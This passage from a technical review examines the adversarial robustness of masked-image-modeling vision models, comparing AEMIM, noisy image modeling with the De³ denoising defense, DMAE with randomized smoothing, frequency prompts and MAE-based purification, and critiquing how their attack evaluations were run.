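
At 800 epochs, AEMIM's ImageNet accuracy is 0.5 points above MAE's, but each AEMIM epoch takes more than twice as long. Training MAE for 1,600 epochs takes slightly less time than training AEMIM for 800 and reduces the gap to 0.2 points, which is less than one standard error if the two models' test samples are treated as independent. The efficiency gain is clearer for Fast AEMIM, which matches the 1,600-epoch MAE's accuracy in about two thirds of the time.

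The baseline matters too. Huang and colleagues' MAE, also pretrained for 800 epochs, reached 83.6%, which would reduce AEMIM's lead to 0.2 points.

The gains on shifted images are larger and harder to attribute to extra computation. At 800 epochs, AEMIM leads MAE by 2.1 to 2.7 points on the first three shifted sets, and its ImageNet-C error is 2.6 points lower. Extending MAE's pretraining from 800 to 1,600 epochs changes these scores by at most 0.6 points. AEMIM pretrained for 300 epochs beats the 1,600-epoch MAE on every shifted set except ImageNet-A.

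These gains depend on the model. With ViT-S, AEMIM improved accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet-R and 1.1 on sketches, but left the ImageNet-C error unchanged and slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. When added to SimMIM with a Swin-B encoder, AEMIM improved all four of these scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points and ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.2.

It is unclear whether the gains require an attack. Xiang and colleagues tried one, two and three attack steps and found little difference between them. They did not try zero steps, which would have left only the random noise that the attack starts from.

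### AEMIM under attack

Xiang and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuned models on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Under one-step FGSM at 1/255, AEMIM had 44.3% accuracy and the 1,600-epoch MAE had 42.8%. At 8/255, MAE was ahead, with 33.0% to AEMIM's 32.1%. These figures are weak evidence about robustness, because a single large step often misses harmful perturbations, as it did with You and colleagues' MAE.

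The 20-step PGD results are more informative. With a budget of about 0.5/255, AEMIM kept 16.0% accuracy and the 1,600-epoch MAE kept 11.9%. This gap of about 205 images is nearly six standard errors, even under the pessimistic assumption of independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. However, the comparison covers only one pretrained model of each kind.

AEMIM therefore appears to make it somewhat harder for PGD to find small perturbations that fool the classifier, but it doesn't make the classifier robust. Huang and colleagues' supervised model beat MAE by about 12 points under a similar attack, so AEMIM is probably still more fragile than an ordinary supervised ViT. Xiang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. That attack left Huang and colleagues' MAE with very little accuracy, and it could eliminate most of AEMIM's four-point lead.

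Accuracy on shifted images, such as blurred photographs or sketches, can't replace a test against gradient-based attacks, because these shifts don't depend on the model's gradients. AEMIM classifies 36.5% of ImageNet sketches correctly, but only 16.0% of photographs after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most half a brightness level.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that AEMIM is less robust than adversarially trained models. They used only ordinary fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether AEMIM weights are a better starting point for adversarial training than MAE weights. The gains on shifted images make this worth testing, but they don't predict how the comparison would turn out.

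### Perturbed positions and learned masks

AdPE (adversarial positional embeddings) perturbs the position information of the hidden patches, not the pixels. One version adds a small vector to the patches' position embeddings, and another shifts their coordinates before the model computes the embeddings. Both perturbations increase the reconstruction error, which should make it harder to predict a hidden patch from its neighbors alone.

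The method adds less than 1.5% to the computing time because one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the perturbation and the model's weights. Wang and colleagues also found that the first layer of their AdPE encoder attended to a wider area of the image than MAE's did, as they had intended.

A ViT-B pretrained with AdPE for 1,600 epochs reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with MAE's 83.6%. Most of this gain came from two changes that Wang and colleagues made to MAE before adding the adversarial shifts. Pretraining on several small crops of each image raised accuracy to 83.9%, and encoding the distances between patches instead of their absolute positions raised it to 84.17%. The adversarial shifts added only 0.19 points, bringing it to 84.36%.

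The finished classifiers were not attacked. Training on shifted positions gives little reason to expect resistance to pixel perturbations, because an attacker who alters an image can't change the position embeddings inside the model.

*Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) introduces ADIOS, which trains an encoder against a second network that chooses which parts of an image to hide. The encoder learns to give the masked and unmasked images similar features, while the masking network learns to make those features differ. A penalty discourages masks that hide everything or nothing. The learned masks often cover whole objects, recognizable parts or the background.

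ADIOS adds its masks to existing label-free methods that compare two views of an image, including BYOL, and does not reconstruct pixels. On a reduced-resolution set of 100 ImageNet classes, it raised the linear-probe accuracy of a small ViT pretrained with BYOL from 39.7% to 49.2%. For a convolutional network pretrained with SimCLR, the gain was only 0.8 points. Shi and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test ADIOS on the full ImageNet.

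The ADIOS robustness test replaces the background of each photograph. With backgrounds taken from random classes, ADIOS improved accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over three label-free methods, compared with 1.0 point on the original photographs. This suggests that its features depend less on misleading backgrounds. The test does not include attacks that leave the background in place and alter the object's pixels. Qi and Shah's comparison of adversarial pretraining methods lists clean accuracies for AdPE and ADIOS, but no accuracy under attack for either.

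## Noisy image modeling and its denoising defense

MAE, MIMIR and AEMIM all discard the decoder after pretraining, but You et al. kept it. They pretrained networks to remove random noise instead of filling in hidden patches, then used the trained denoiser to clean each test image before classifying it. Almost all of the robustness comes from this denoising step, since the same classifiers had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without it.

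### Noise in place of masks

Noisy image modeling (NIM) keeps the architecture, target and training settings of MAE or SimMIM and changes only how it damages the image. It adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value:

$$\min_{E,h}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\;\mathcal D\big(h(E(x+\sigma\eta)),\,x\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

E is the encoder, h is the decoder and 𝒟 is the usual measure of reconstruction error. Each entry of η is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the typical size of the noise in brightness levels. Noise affects the whole image, so the error is computed over every pixel. The encoder also processes all 196 patches, so 800 epochs with MAE's architecture require 800 full encoder passes per image, compared with the equivalent of about 200 for MAE.

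You et al. argue that this objective teaches the encoder to ignore noise. Suppose a second decoder h′ could recover a clean image from that image's features, so that h′(E(x)) ≈ x. Replacing the target x with h′(E(x)) turns the objective into a distance between the features of the noisy image and those of the clean one. But the two sets of features pass through different decoders before they are compared, so they can differ even when both decoders output the same image. The argument therefore doesn't prove that the features are stable.

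### Why the noise level varies

Masked models usually hide a fixed share of each image. When You and colleagues fixed the noise level σ during pretraining, the model reconstructed images well only at noise levels close to σ. The defense couldn't be adjusted afterward, because using a different noise level at test time lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

They therefore drew σ from a gamma distribution with shape 25 and scale 3, which has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Most training images thus had moderate noise, but the noise varied enough for the model to learn other levels. Swapping the two parameters keeps the mean at 75 but raises the standard deviation to about 43, and models pretrained this way did worse.

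The shape of the distribution may matter too. They also tried a uniform distribution between 50 and 100, which has the same mean and nearly the same spread as the gamma distribution but never exceeds 100, while the gamma distribution does in about 6% of draws. Gamma distributions generally gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than uniform ones, perhaps because the defense works best with heavy noise. The defense's strongest reported setting uses a noise level of 140, which the gamma distribution exceeds in only about one draw in 5,000.

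### Add noise, denoise, classify

You and colleagues call the defense De³, short for "denoising by decoder for adversarial defense". For an image x′ that may contain an attack, the predicted label is

$$\hat y=c\big(h(E(x'+\sigma_{\text{test}}\,\eta))\big).$$

The defense adds fresh noise to the image, removes it with the frozen encoder and decoder, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier is a separate copy of the encoder, fine-tuned on labeled images for 100 epochs. Each prediction therefore needs two encoder passes and a decoder pass, more than twice the computation of the classifier alone.

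Even a good denoiser changes an image slightly, so the classifier was fine-tuned on images that had been noised and then denoised. The noise level varied uniformly from 0 to 30, far below the 70 and 140 used in the main tests. Fine-tuning at the test noise levels might raise clean accuracy.

De³ is meant to drown out a small perturbation with large random noise, then remove both with the denoiser. At a budget of 4/255, noise with a standard deviation of 70 is 17.5 times as large as the biggest change an attacker can make to a pixel value, and noise with a standard deviation of 140 is 35 times as large.

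This comparison overstates how much the noise protects, because it holds only for a single pixel value and the attacker coordinates changes across all 150,528. A perturbation that shifts every value by 4 levels has an l2 length of 4 × √150,528, or about 1,550. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 70 along any fixed direction in the space of images, including the attacker's. The perturbation is therefore about 22 times the typical noise in that direction, and still about 11 times when the noise level is 140. The noise can't hide the attack by itself, so the denoiser has to remove the perturbation as something that doesn't belong in a natural image.

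### Results on ImageNet

You et al. tested ViT-B at 4/255 with the same attacks they had used on the undefended MAE and SimMIM models. They also adapted De³ to ordinary masked models by masking each test image again and reconstructing it. The figures are percentages.

| Pretraining | Damage added at test time | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75% masking | 44.96 | 36.38 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
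| NIM with MAE's design | none | 82.58 | 31.66 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| NIM with MAE's design | noise, σ = 70 | 78.68 | 53.66 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| NIM with MAE's design | noise, σ = 140 | 70.69 | 53.12 | 39.82 | 33.70 |
| SimMIM | 60% masking | 43.05 | 34.29 | 7.39 | 1.82 |
| NIM with SimMIM's design | noise, σ = 70 | 76.23 | 51.84 | 33.41 | 21.70 |
| NIM with SimMIM's design | noise, σ = 140 | 68.76 | 51.67 | 37.45 | 32.46 |

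With MAE's design, increasing the noise from 70 to 140 lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 10.5 points. Accuracy under FGSM hardly changes, so testing with FGSM alone would not have shown this gain.

Masking the images again is a poor defense because it leaves the perturbation at full strength in the visible patches and removes most of the information the classifier needs. The reconstructions are also worse than NIM's. Calculated from the published quality scores, the typical error per pixel value is about 23 levels for MAE with 75% masking, 11 for NIM at noise 70 and 14 at noise 140. Masked models trained to reconstruct every patch, including the visible ones, had better clean accuracy but still trailed NIM.

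Even NIM's reconstruction error is much larger than the 4-level perturbation that NIM is meant to remove. But this error, like blur, isn't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, so replacing the perturbation with it can still help the classifier.

Noisy pretraining was no better than masking as a starting point for adversarial training. Training from NIM weights gave 34.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.56% from MAE weights, a difference of only 14 images in 5,000. NIM's advantage therefore comes from its usable denoiser rather than from better features.

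De³ at noise 140 comes close to both of these models without any adversarial training, and its clean accuracy of 70.69% is about a point higher. Users can also adjust its balance of clean and robust accuracy at any time by changing the noise level, while an adversarially trained model has to be retrained. At one setting, De³ had 79.37% clean accuracy and 31.25% under PGD. You et al. report a loss of only 2% in clean accuracy at this setting, but the table shows a loss of 3.2 points relative to the undefended NIM model.

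However, these adversarially trained models had only 20 epochs of training, and You and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more careful adversarial training in other work had surpassed De³. For example, Singh and colleagues' ViT-B beats De³'s strongest reported setting by over 16 points under AutoAttack.

### Attacking a defense that changes every time

De³ draws new noise for every prediction, so the gradient that an attacker computes also changes every time. A step that would have fooled the classifier with one noise draw may fail with the next. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over m draws before each step:

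$$\bar g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{x}\,L\big(c(h(E(x+\delta+\sigma\eta_i))),\,y\big).$$

Averaging the gradient over m draws keeps the part that all draws share and reduces the random part by a factor of √m. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the random part is normally distributed with a standard deviation five times the size of the shared part. A single draw then gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

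You and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, which averages gradients in this way, by default over 20 draws. This version is suitable, but it is a narrower test than the usual ensemble because it runs only two gradient-based attacks and leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. They mention no other version, so their adversarially trained models may have faced this narrower test too.

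The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack roughly indicates how much the randomness weakened PGD, the simpler attack. For the adversarially trained models in the same experiments, which have no randomness, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than ten-step PGD did. For De³ with MAE's design, the gap was 11.4 points at noise 70 and 6.1 points at noise 140. Noisy gradients therefore probably raised the PGD score at noise 70 considerably.

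The smaller gap at noise 140 is harder to interpret. The defense may be stronger there, or the heavier noise may make the gradients so variable that 20 draws are too few for AutoAttack as well. Repeating the attack with 50, 100 and 200 draws would show which. If accuracy kept falling as the number of draws increased, the 33.70% would be too high.

In another experiment, You and colleagues gave a PGD attacker with a budget of 2/255 the exact noise that the defense would use. De³ was much less accurate than against an attacker who didn't know the noise, but still more accurate than an undefended model. Both the denoising and the uncertainty about the noise therefore contribute to the protection. The researchers consider such an attacker unrealistic, since the defense draws its noise only when it classifies the image. But an attacker can exploit the randomness without knowing the noise, by submitting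 the same image repeatedly. If De³ classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one error.

An attacker could also target the denoiser directly and try to make it reconstruct a misleading picture. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) used a version of PGD to produce adversarial examples for denoising networks. Attacks on one denoiser also worked on others, so keeping De³'s weights secret might not protect it. Adversarial training made a denoiser more resistant to these attacks and even improved its results on ordinary Gaussian noise, so it might also strengthen De³.

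De³'s AutoAttack scores come from its inventors' own tests with one reasonable attack, and no later study appears to have designed an attack specifically for it. The scores are therefore best read as upper limits on its robustness.

### From one noisy prediction to a guarantee

Classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a majority vote would make De³'s answers more stable. Randomized smoothing does this with any classifier and adds a mathematical guarantee. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often:

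$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;P\big(f(x+\sigma\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's l2 length is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

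The proof uses the fact that a small shift barely changes a wide noise distribution. Moving the image by a distance r moves the distribution by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the leading class from the others and the attacker moves straight toward it. The leading class's probability then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and it can't fall further for any network. In practice, researchers assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. The radius is then R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the distance at which the leading class's probability could drop to one half.

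In an example with pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". The true probability of that label could be slightly below 0.9, so the procedure uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, the radius is 0.5 × 1.23 = 0.61.

No attack within that radius can change the vote, but 0.61 is a small distance when spread over a whole image. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.61/388 to each value, or 0.4 brightness levels. Guaranteeing robustness at the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1.

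The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931, and the radius is 3.2σ. That is 0.8 for σ = 0.25, 1.6 for σ = 0.5 and 3.2 for σ = 1. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius rises only to 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives a general approximation for how much the radius shrinks with fewer copies.

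De³ with majority voting could have the same kind of guarantee, because the theorem applies to any classifier, including one that starts with a denoiser. You et al. did not compute a guarantee. At noise 140, or σ = 0.55 on the 0–1 scale, voting over 10,000 noisy copies could certify a radius of at most 1.76. That radius would guarantee protection against changes of about 1.2 levels per pixel value, far short of the 4 levels in their attacks.

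### Denoising masked autoencoders

A few months before De³, *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined masking with noise to prepare networks for randomized smoothing. Its denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) adds noise of σ = 0.25, about 64 brightness levels, hides 75% of the patches and reconstructs the clean image. The loss covers every patch because the visible ones also need denoising.

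Unlike De³, DMAE discards the decoder after pretraining. Its encoder classifies noisy images directly, which makes the thousands of predictions per image much faster. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) groups DMAE with methods that denoise images before classifying them, but DMAE has no separate denoising step at test time.

Fine-tuning uses labeled images with added noise and a loss that rewards correct answers, similar predictions for different noise draws, and confident predictions. For ViT-L with σ = 0.5, the part of the loss that encourages agreement and confidence raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 45.8% to 53.7%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above the stated value.

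To check whether noise in pretraining helps, Wu and colleagues froze the DMAE and MAE encoders and trained a linear classifier on each. With σ = 0.25, DMAE certified 45.3% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 13.3% for MAE. DMAE's features are clearly more stable under Gaussian noise, which it was pretrained on. But a frozen encoder can't adapt, so this test probably overstates the advantage DMAE would keep if both encoders were fully fine-tuned with noise.

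The fully fine-tuned DMAE models did much better and set a record at the time. At σ = 0.25, ViT-L had 81.7% accuracy without an attack and certified 73.6% of images at radius 0.5. At σ = 1, its accuracy without an attack fell to 65.7%, but it certified 27.5% of images at radius 3. An image counts as certified at radius 3 only if the model mislabels at most 3 of its 10,000 noisy copies.

The certified accuracies are best read alongside these ordinary ones. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer, so every image it labels correctly is certified at any radius. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, such a classifier would be right on only about 0.1% of images.

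### What has surpassed DMAE

When DMAE appeared, its main rival was a method by Carlini and colleagues that removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, and then classifies the result with a BEiT model. The two networks together have 857 million parameters, compared with 304 million for DMAE's ViT-L.

Several newer methods build on this approach. *DensePure* (2022) uses the same two networks but denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, and takes a vote. FT-CADIS, from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images that still show the right object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, fine-tunes the classifier on the denoising errors that most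 disrupt its predictions.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) introduces rRCM, which needs no denoiser at test time because contrastive pretraining teaches a ViT to produce similar features for versions of an image with different amounts of noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, by l2 radius. Each row combines the best results from models trained with different noise levels, so no single model achieves all the results in a row.

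| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DMAE, ViT-B | 69.6 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| DMAE, ViT-L | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| FT-CADIS | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | – |
| rRCM, largest model | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

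The FT-CADIS and rRCM papers both claim state-of-the-art results, but their ImageNet comparisons omit DMAE. DMAE's ViT-L beats both methods at every radius they share, and even its ViT-B beats rRCM. However, FT-CADIS uses a ViT-B classifier, and it beats DMAE's ViT-B at three of the four radii with the help of a 552-million-parameter diffusion model.

Hedayatnia and colleagues' results are about the same as those of DMAE's ViT-L. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is up to 5 points and differences of one or two points mean little.

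DensePure scores higher than DMAE's ViT-L at every radius except 3, but its test may have been easier. The original diffusion method scored 47.0% at radius 1.5 in DensePure's evaluation, compared with 38.1% in the table. DensePure improved on the 47.0% by 7.6 points, while DMAE's ViT-L improved on the 38.1% by 15.6. DMAE's gain over the diffusion method was larger than DensePure's at every radius except 0.5.

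DensePure is also very slow. With 10,000 noisy copies and only 5 votes per copy, Lei and colleagues needed 52 minutes to certify one image on a single GPU. Running the 40 votes per copy used for the published results would take several hours. The base version of rRCM took 6 seconds, and DMAE's ViT-B should be about as fast, since it also classifies each noisy copy in one pass through a ViT.

On CIFAR-10, newer methods have overtaken DMAE at larger radii. After 50 extra epochs of pretraining on CIFAR-10 images, DMAE's ViT-B certified 80.8% at radius 0.25, 49.7% at 0.75 and 37.7% at 1.0. FT-CADIS reached 80.3%, 54.5% and 39.9% at the same radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used a much smaller convolutional classifier behind their diffusion model, certified only 69.6% at 0.25 but 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0.

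## Changing or repairing the image at test time with MAE models

De³ and DMAE need networks pretrained on noisy images, but other test-time defenses work with an ordinary MAE. One adds a learned pattern to each image before an MAE-pretrained classifier processes it. Others use the autoencoder to repair images for a separate classifier.

### One frequency pattern per cluster

Huang and colleagues blamed MAE's fragility on its reliance on medium and high frequencies. Their main defense adds learned patterns, called prompts, to the image at those frequencies and leaves the fine-tuned classifier unchanged.

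They first group the training images into 1,000 clusters according to the encoder's features. Each cluster has a center c_i and its own prompt p_i. At test time, the defense finds the center closest to the image x and adds that cluster's prompt:

$$x_p=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(x)+m\cdot p_k\big),\qquad k=\arg\min_i\|E(x)-c_i\|_2^2.$$

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, and the mask m blocks the lowest frequencies, those within a radius of one eighth of the image size. The classifier processes both x and x_p, and the defense adds the two sets of class scores. Training the prompts takes 100 epochs on labeled, unaltered images.

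The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. The budget for PGD and AutoAttack is 1/255.

| Version | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE without prompts | 83.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompts, default | 82.7 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| Prompts, differentiable cluster choice | 82.7 | 53.8 | 68.6 | 14.0 |
| One prompt for all images | 78.3 | 35.2 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| Prompts at low and medium frequencies | 83.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

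The choice of frequencies, the use of clusters and the number of clusters all affect accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy was 12.2% with 500 clusters and 9.2% with 1,500. The prompts also helped other models, raising AutoAttack accuracy to 11.9% for the supervised model, 8.9% for PeCo and 5.7% for BEiT. MAE had the lowest accuracy of these models without prompts and the highest with them.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

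With the default prompts, the model classifies at least 53.4% of the test images correctly under PGD but not under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks is 1.9 points without prompts, and it was about 5 points for You and colleagues' adversarially trained models. The gap with prompts is about ten times the larger of these, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Harmful perturbations exist for at least 84% of the images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack, but PGD usually fails to find them.

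The choice of cluster is one likely cause. A tiny change to the image almost never changes which cluster center is closest, so this step gives the attacker no gradient. The default attack computes gradients only through the classifier and isn't designed to make the defense choose the wrong prompt. Making it do so might be easy, since Pulfer and colleagues readily changed the features of a frozen MAE encoder.

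Overconfidence could be another cause. The prompts are trained to lower the cross-entropy loss, and if a cluster contains mostly one class, its prompt can do this by raising that class's score. The resulting overconfidence could stop PGD but not attacks that use AutoAttack's second loss. Croce and Hein's remedy of dividing the scores by a constant would test this.

Huang and colleagues instead argue that the prompts fill the medium and high frequencies and so leave less room for adversarial perturbations. But for a given cluster, the defense adds the same pattern to the clean and attacked images. The attacker can still change every pixel by the full budget, so the set of permitted perturbations is as large as before. Any protection must therefore come from how the classifier responds to images with the pattern added.

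### Does the differentiable version rule out masking?

To check for gradient masking, Huang and colleagues replaced the hard choice of cluster with a Gumbel-softmax, which gives every cluster a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{(s_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

The score s_i is higher for closer centers, g_i is random noise, and τ is a temperature. The weights change smoothly with the image, so gradients can be computed through the choice. Accuracy stayed high under PGD and rose under C&W, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the robustness did not come from obfuscated gradients.

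Their results don't support this conclusion. PGD accuracy fell by 15.5 points, which suggests that the blocked gradient had been protecting the default version. The remaining 39.8-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is far too large for a model with useful gradients.

The higher C&W accuracy is also a warning sign. More gradient information should help an attacker, or at worst make no difference, since the attacker can ignore it. The Gumbel-softmax changes the defense as well as the attack, so the comparison isn't clean, but the higher accuracy may only mean that the new version is harder to attack with C&W. The attacker needs to average gradients over its noise, as with De³. At a low temperature, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the gradient through the choice nearly vanishes again.

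A better test would keep the original defense for every prediction and use smooth weights only to compute the attacker's gradients, so that the attack targets the defense people would use.

If the AutoAttack figures are correct, the prompts still provide some protection. An accuracy of 14% to 16% is well above the 2.3% that Huang and colleagues got by pretraining with a perceptual loss. But You and colleagues' ViT-B, adversarially trained from MAE weights, kept 34.56% accuracy at four times the perturbation budget. The prompts' clearest advantage is their clean accuracy, which is 13 points higher than that model's.

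### Repairing an image by gradient descent

Adversarial purification tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classification. Some MAE-based purifiers replace the image's patches. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023), for example, masks patches in turn and predicts each from the others until it has rebuilt the whole image. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) trains a masked autoencoder for purification, with one loss for removing perturbations and another for preserving the image's content.

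Another approach keeps the image but adjusts its pixels to lower a masked autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is higher for attacked images than for clean ones. It takes the same kind of gradient steps as a PGD attack, but uses them to repair the image. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) used this defense to protect ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet. Against PGD at 8/255, it raised accuracy from 0% to 21.34% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 20.38% to 23.21% for an adversarially trained one. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so even an attacker who knew nothing about the repair usually succeeded.

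Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, developed the idea further. Their procedure repeats three steps, up to 150 times with MAE:

1. Hide a random share of the patches (25% on CIFAR-10, 20% on ImageNet) and reconstruct them from the rest.
2. Compute the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the image.
3. Move each pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the error, and clip the result.

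In symbols, with step size λ, each repetition is

$$x^{s+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{s}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s})\big)\Big).$$

Dou and colleagues explain the method through attention. In their example, MAE reconstructs a patch of a clean image mainly from similar patches, but when the image is attacked, it relies on distant, unrelated ones. They measured the difference between attention weights for clean and attacked images and found that it rose and fell with the reconstruction error.

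They also give a proof that a large change in attention must increase the error, but one step is invalid. They assume that the squared length of a sum of vectors is at least the sum of their squared lengths, which is false for the numbers 1 and −1, where the first quantity is 0 and the second is 2. The measurements therefore support the method better than the theorem does, but neither shows that lowering the error restores the correct label.

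### Gradients through the repair

In the threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the purifier and the classifier. The main attack takes 200 PGD steps against both together and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. Dou and colleagues describe its gradients as exact, meaning the attack differentiates through the purification.

The evaluation also included BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real defense forward but computes gradients through a simpler substitute. This substitute usually treats the defense as if it left the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MAE version kept 78.89% accuracy under BPDA but only 40.53% under the exact-gradient attack, so testing with BPDA alone would have made it look nearly twice as robust.

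But this difference is hard to explain, because exact gradients through a signed step contain no extra information. A tiny change to the image normally leaves every sign in the update unchanged, so the purifier applies the same correction as before. Wherever the clipping has no effect,

$$\frac{\partial x^{s+1}}{\partial x^{s}}=I.$$

The same is true after 150 steps. The exact gradient is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which the usual form of BPDA also computes. The two attacks must have differed in some other way, such as the number of steps or how the code handled the sign function.

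An attacker needs to know how a larger change in the image would affect the correction. To estimate this, the attack could replace the sign function with a smooth curve when computing gradients. Dou and colleagues don't describe doing this, so the 40.53% may still be too high.

Another of their attacks, which is much weaker, looks for an image that fools the classifier and has a low reconstruction error, so that the purifier will change it little. Even when this attack put most of the weight on misclassification, a stronger version of AMRM-Pure kept 87.24% accuracy, apparently on CIFAR-10, where the exact-gradient attack reduced it to 50.57%. Tsai and colleagues based their claim of robustness to adaptive attacks on the same kind of joint objective. An attacker doesn't need a low reconstruction error, because the attack succeeds whenever the classifier gets the repaired image wrong.

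### Accuracy and computing time

Dou and colleagues tested AMRM-Pure with MAE and with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images. They fine-tuned some of the purifiers on attacks against the whole system, which is a form of adversarial training. The baseline, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

All the classifiers are convolutional, and DiffPure's CIFAR-10 result uses a larger one than the others. The table gives accuracy in percent under the exact-gradient attack, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column gives the time to process ImageNet images in a batch of 32 on one GPU.

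| Purifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50 | 42.20 | 77.51 | 30.15 | 81.54 |
| MAE | 88.57 | 40.53 | 67.53 | 24.75 | 31.51 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 90.09 | 45.15 | 78.85 | 29.48 | 27.38 |
| MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | 75.52 | 32.29 | 79.27 |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | 79.52 | 36.87 | 62.52 |

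Plain MAE is faster than DiffPure on ImageNet but less accurate on both clean and attacked images. MaskDiT gives the best results, and part of the gain seems to come from the repair procedure. When Dou and colleagues used the same MaskDiT model to add and remove noise, as DiffPure does, it kept 42.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 50.57%. The signed steps may also be harder to attack than ordinary denoising, which would explain some of that difference.

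Dou and colleagues switched to AutoAttack to compare their purifier with adversarial training. The fine-tuned MaskDiT version scored 75.83% on CIFAR-10, more than 12 points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, which scored 63.35% and had used a million extra training images. But the purifier's accuracy was only 62.13% under the exact-gradient attack. If each defense is judged by its lowest figure, the purifier trails by 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a test on 512 images.

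On ImageNet, the best purifier reached 36.87%, far below the 54.28% that Xu and colleagues' ViT-B reached under AutoAttack at the same budget. The classifiers differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purification, but it gives little reason to prefer purification for robustness alone.

Testing these defenses also takes a lot of computation. Two hundred steps with 20 draws each require 4,000 purifications per image. At 31.51 seconds per batch, the MAE version would need about 35 hours for 32 ImageNet images and 23 days for 512, not counting the time to compute gradients.

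### Detecting attacked images

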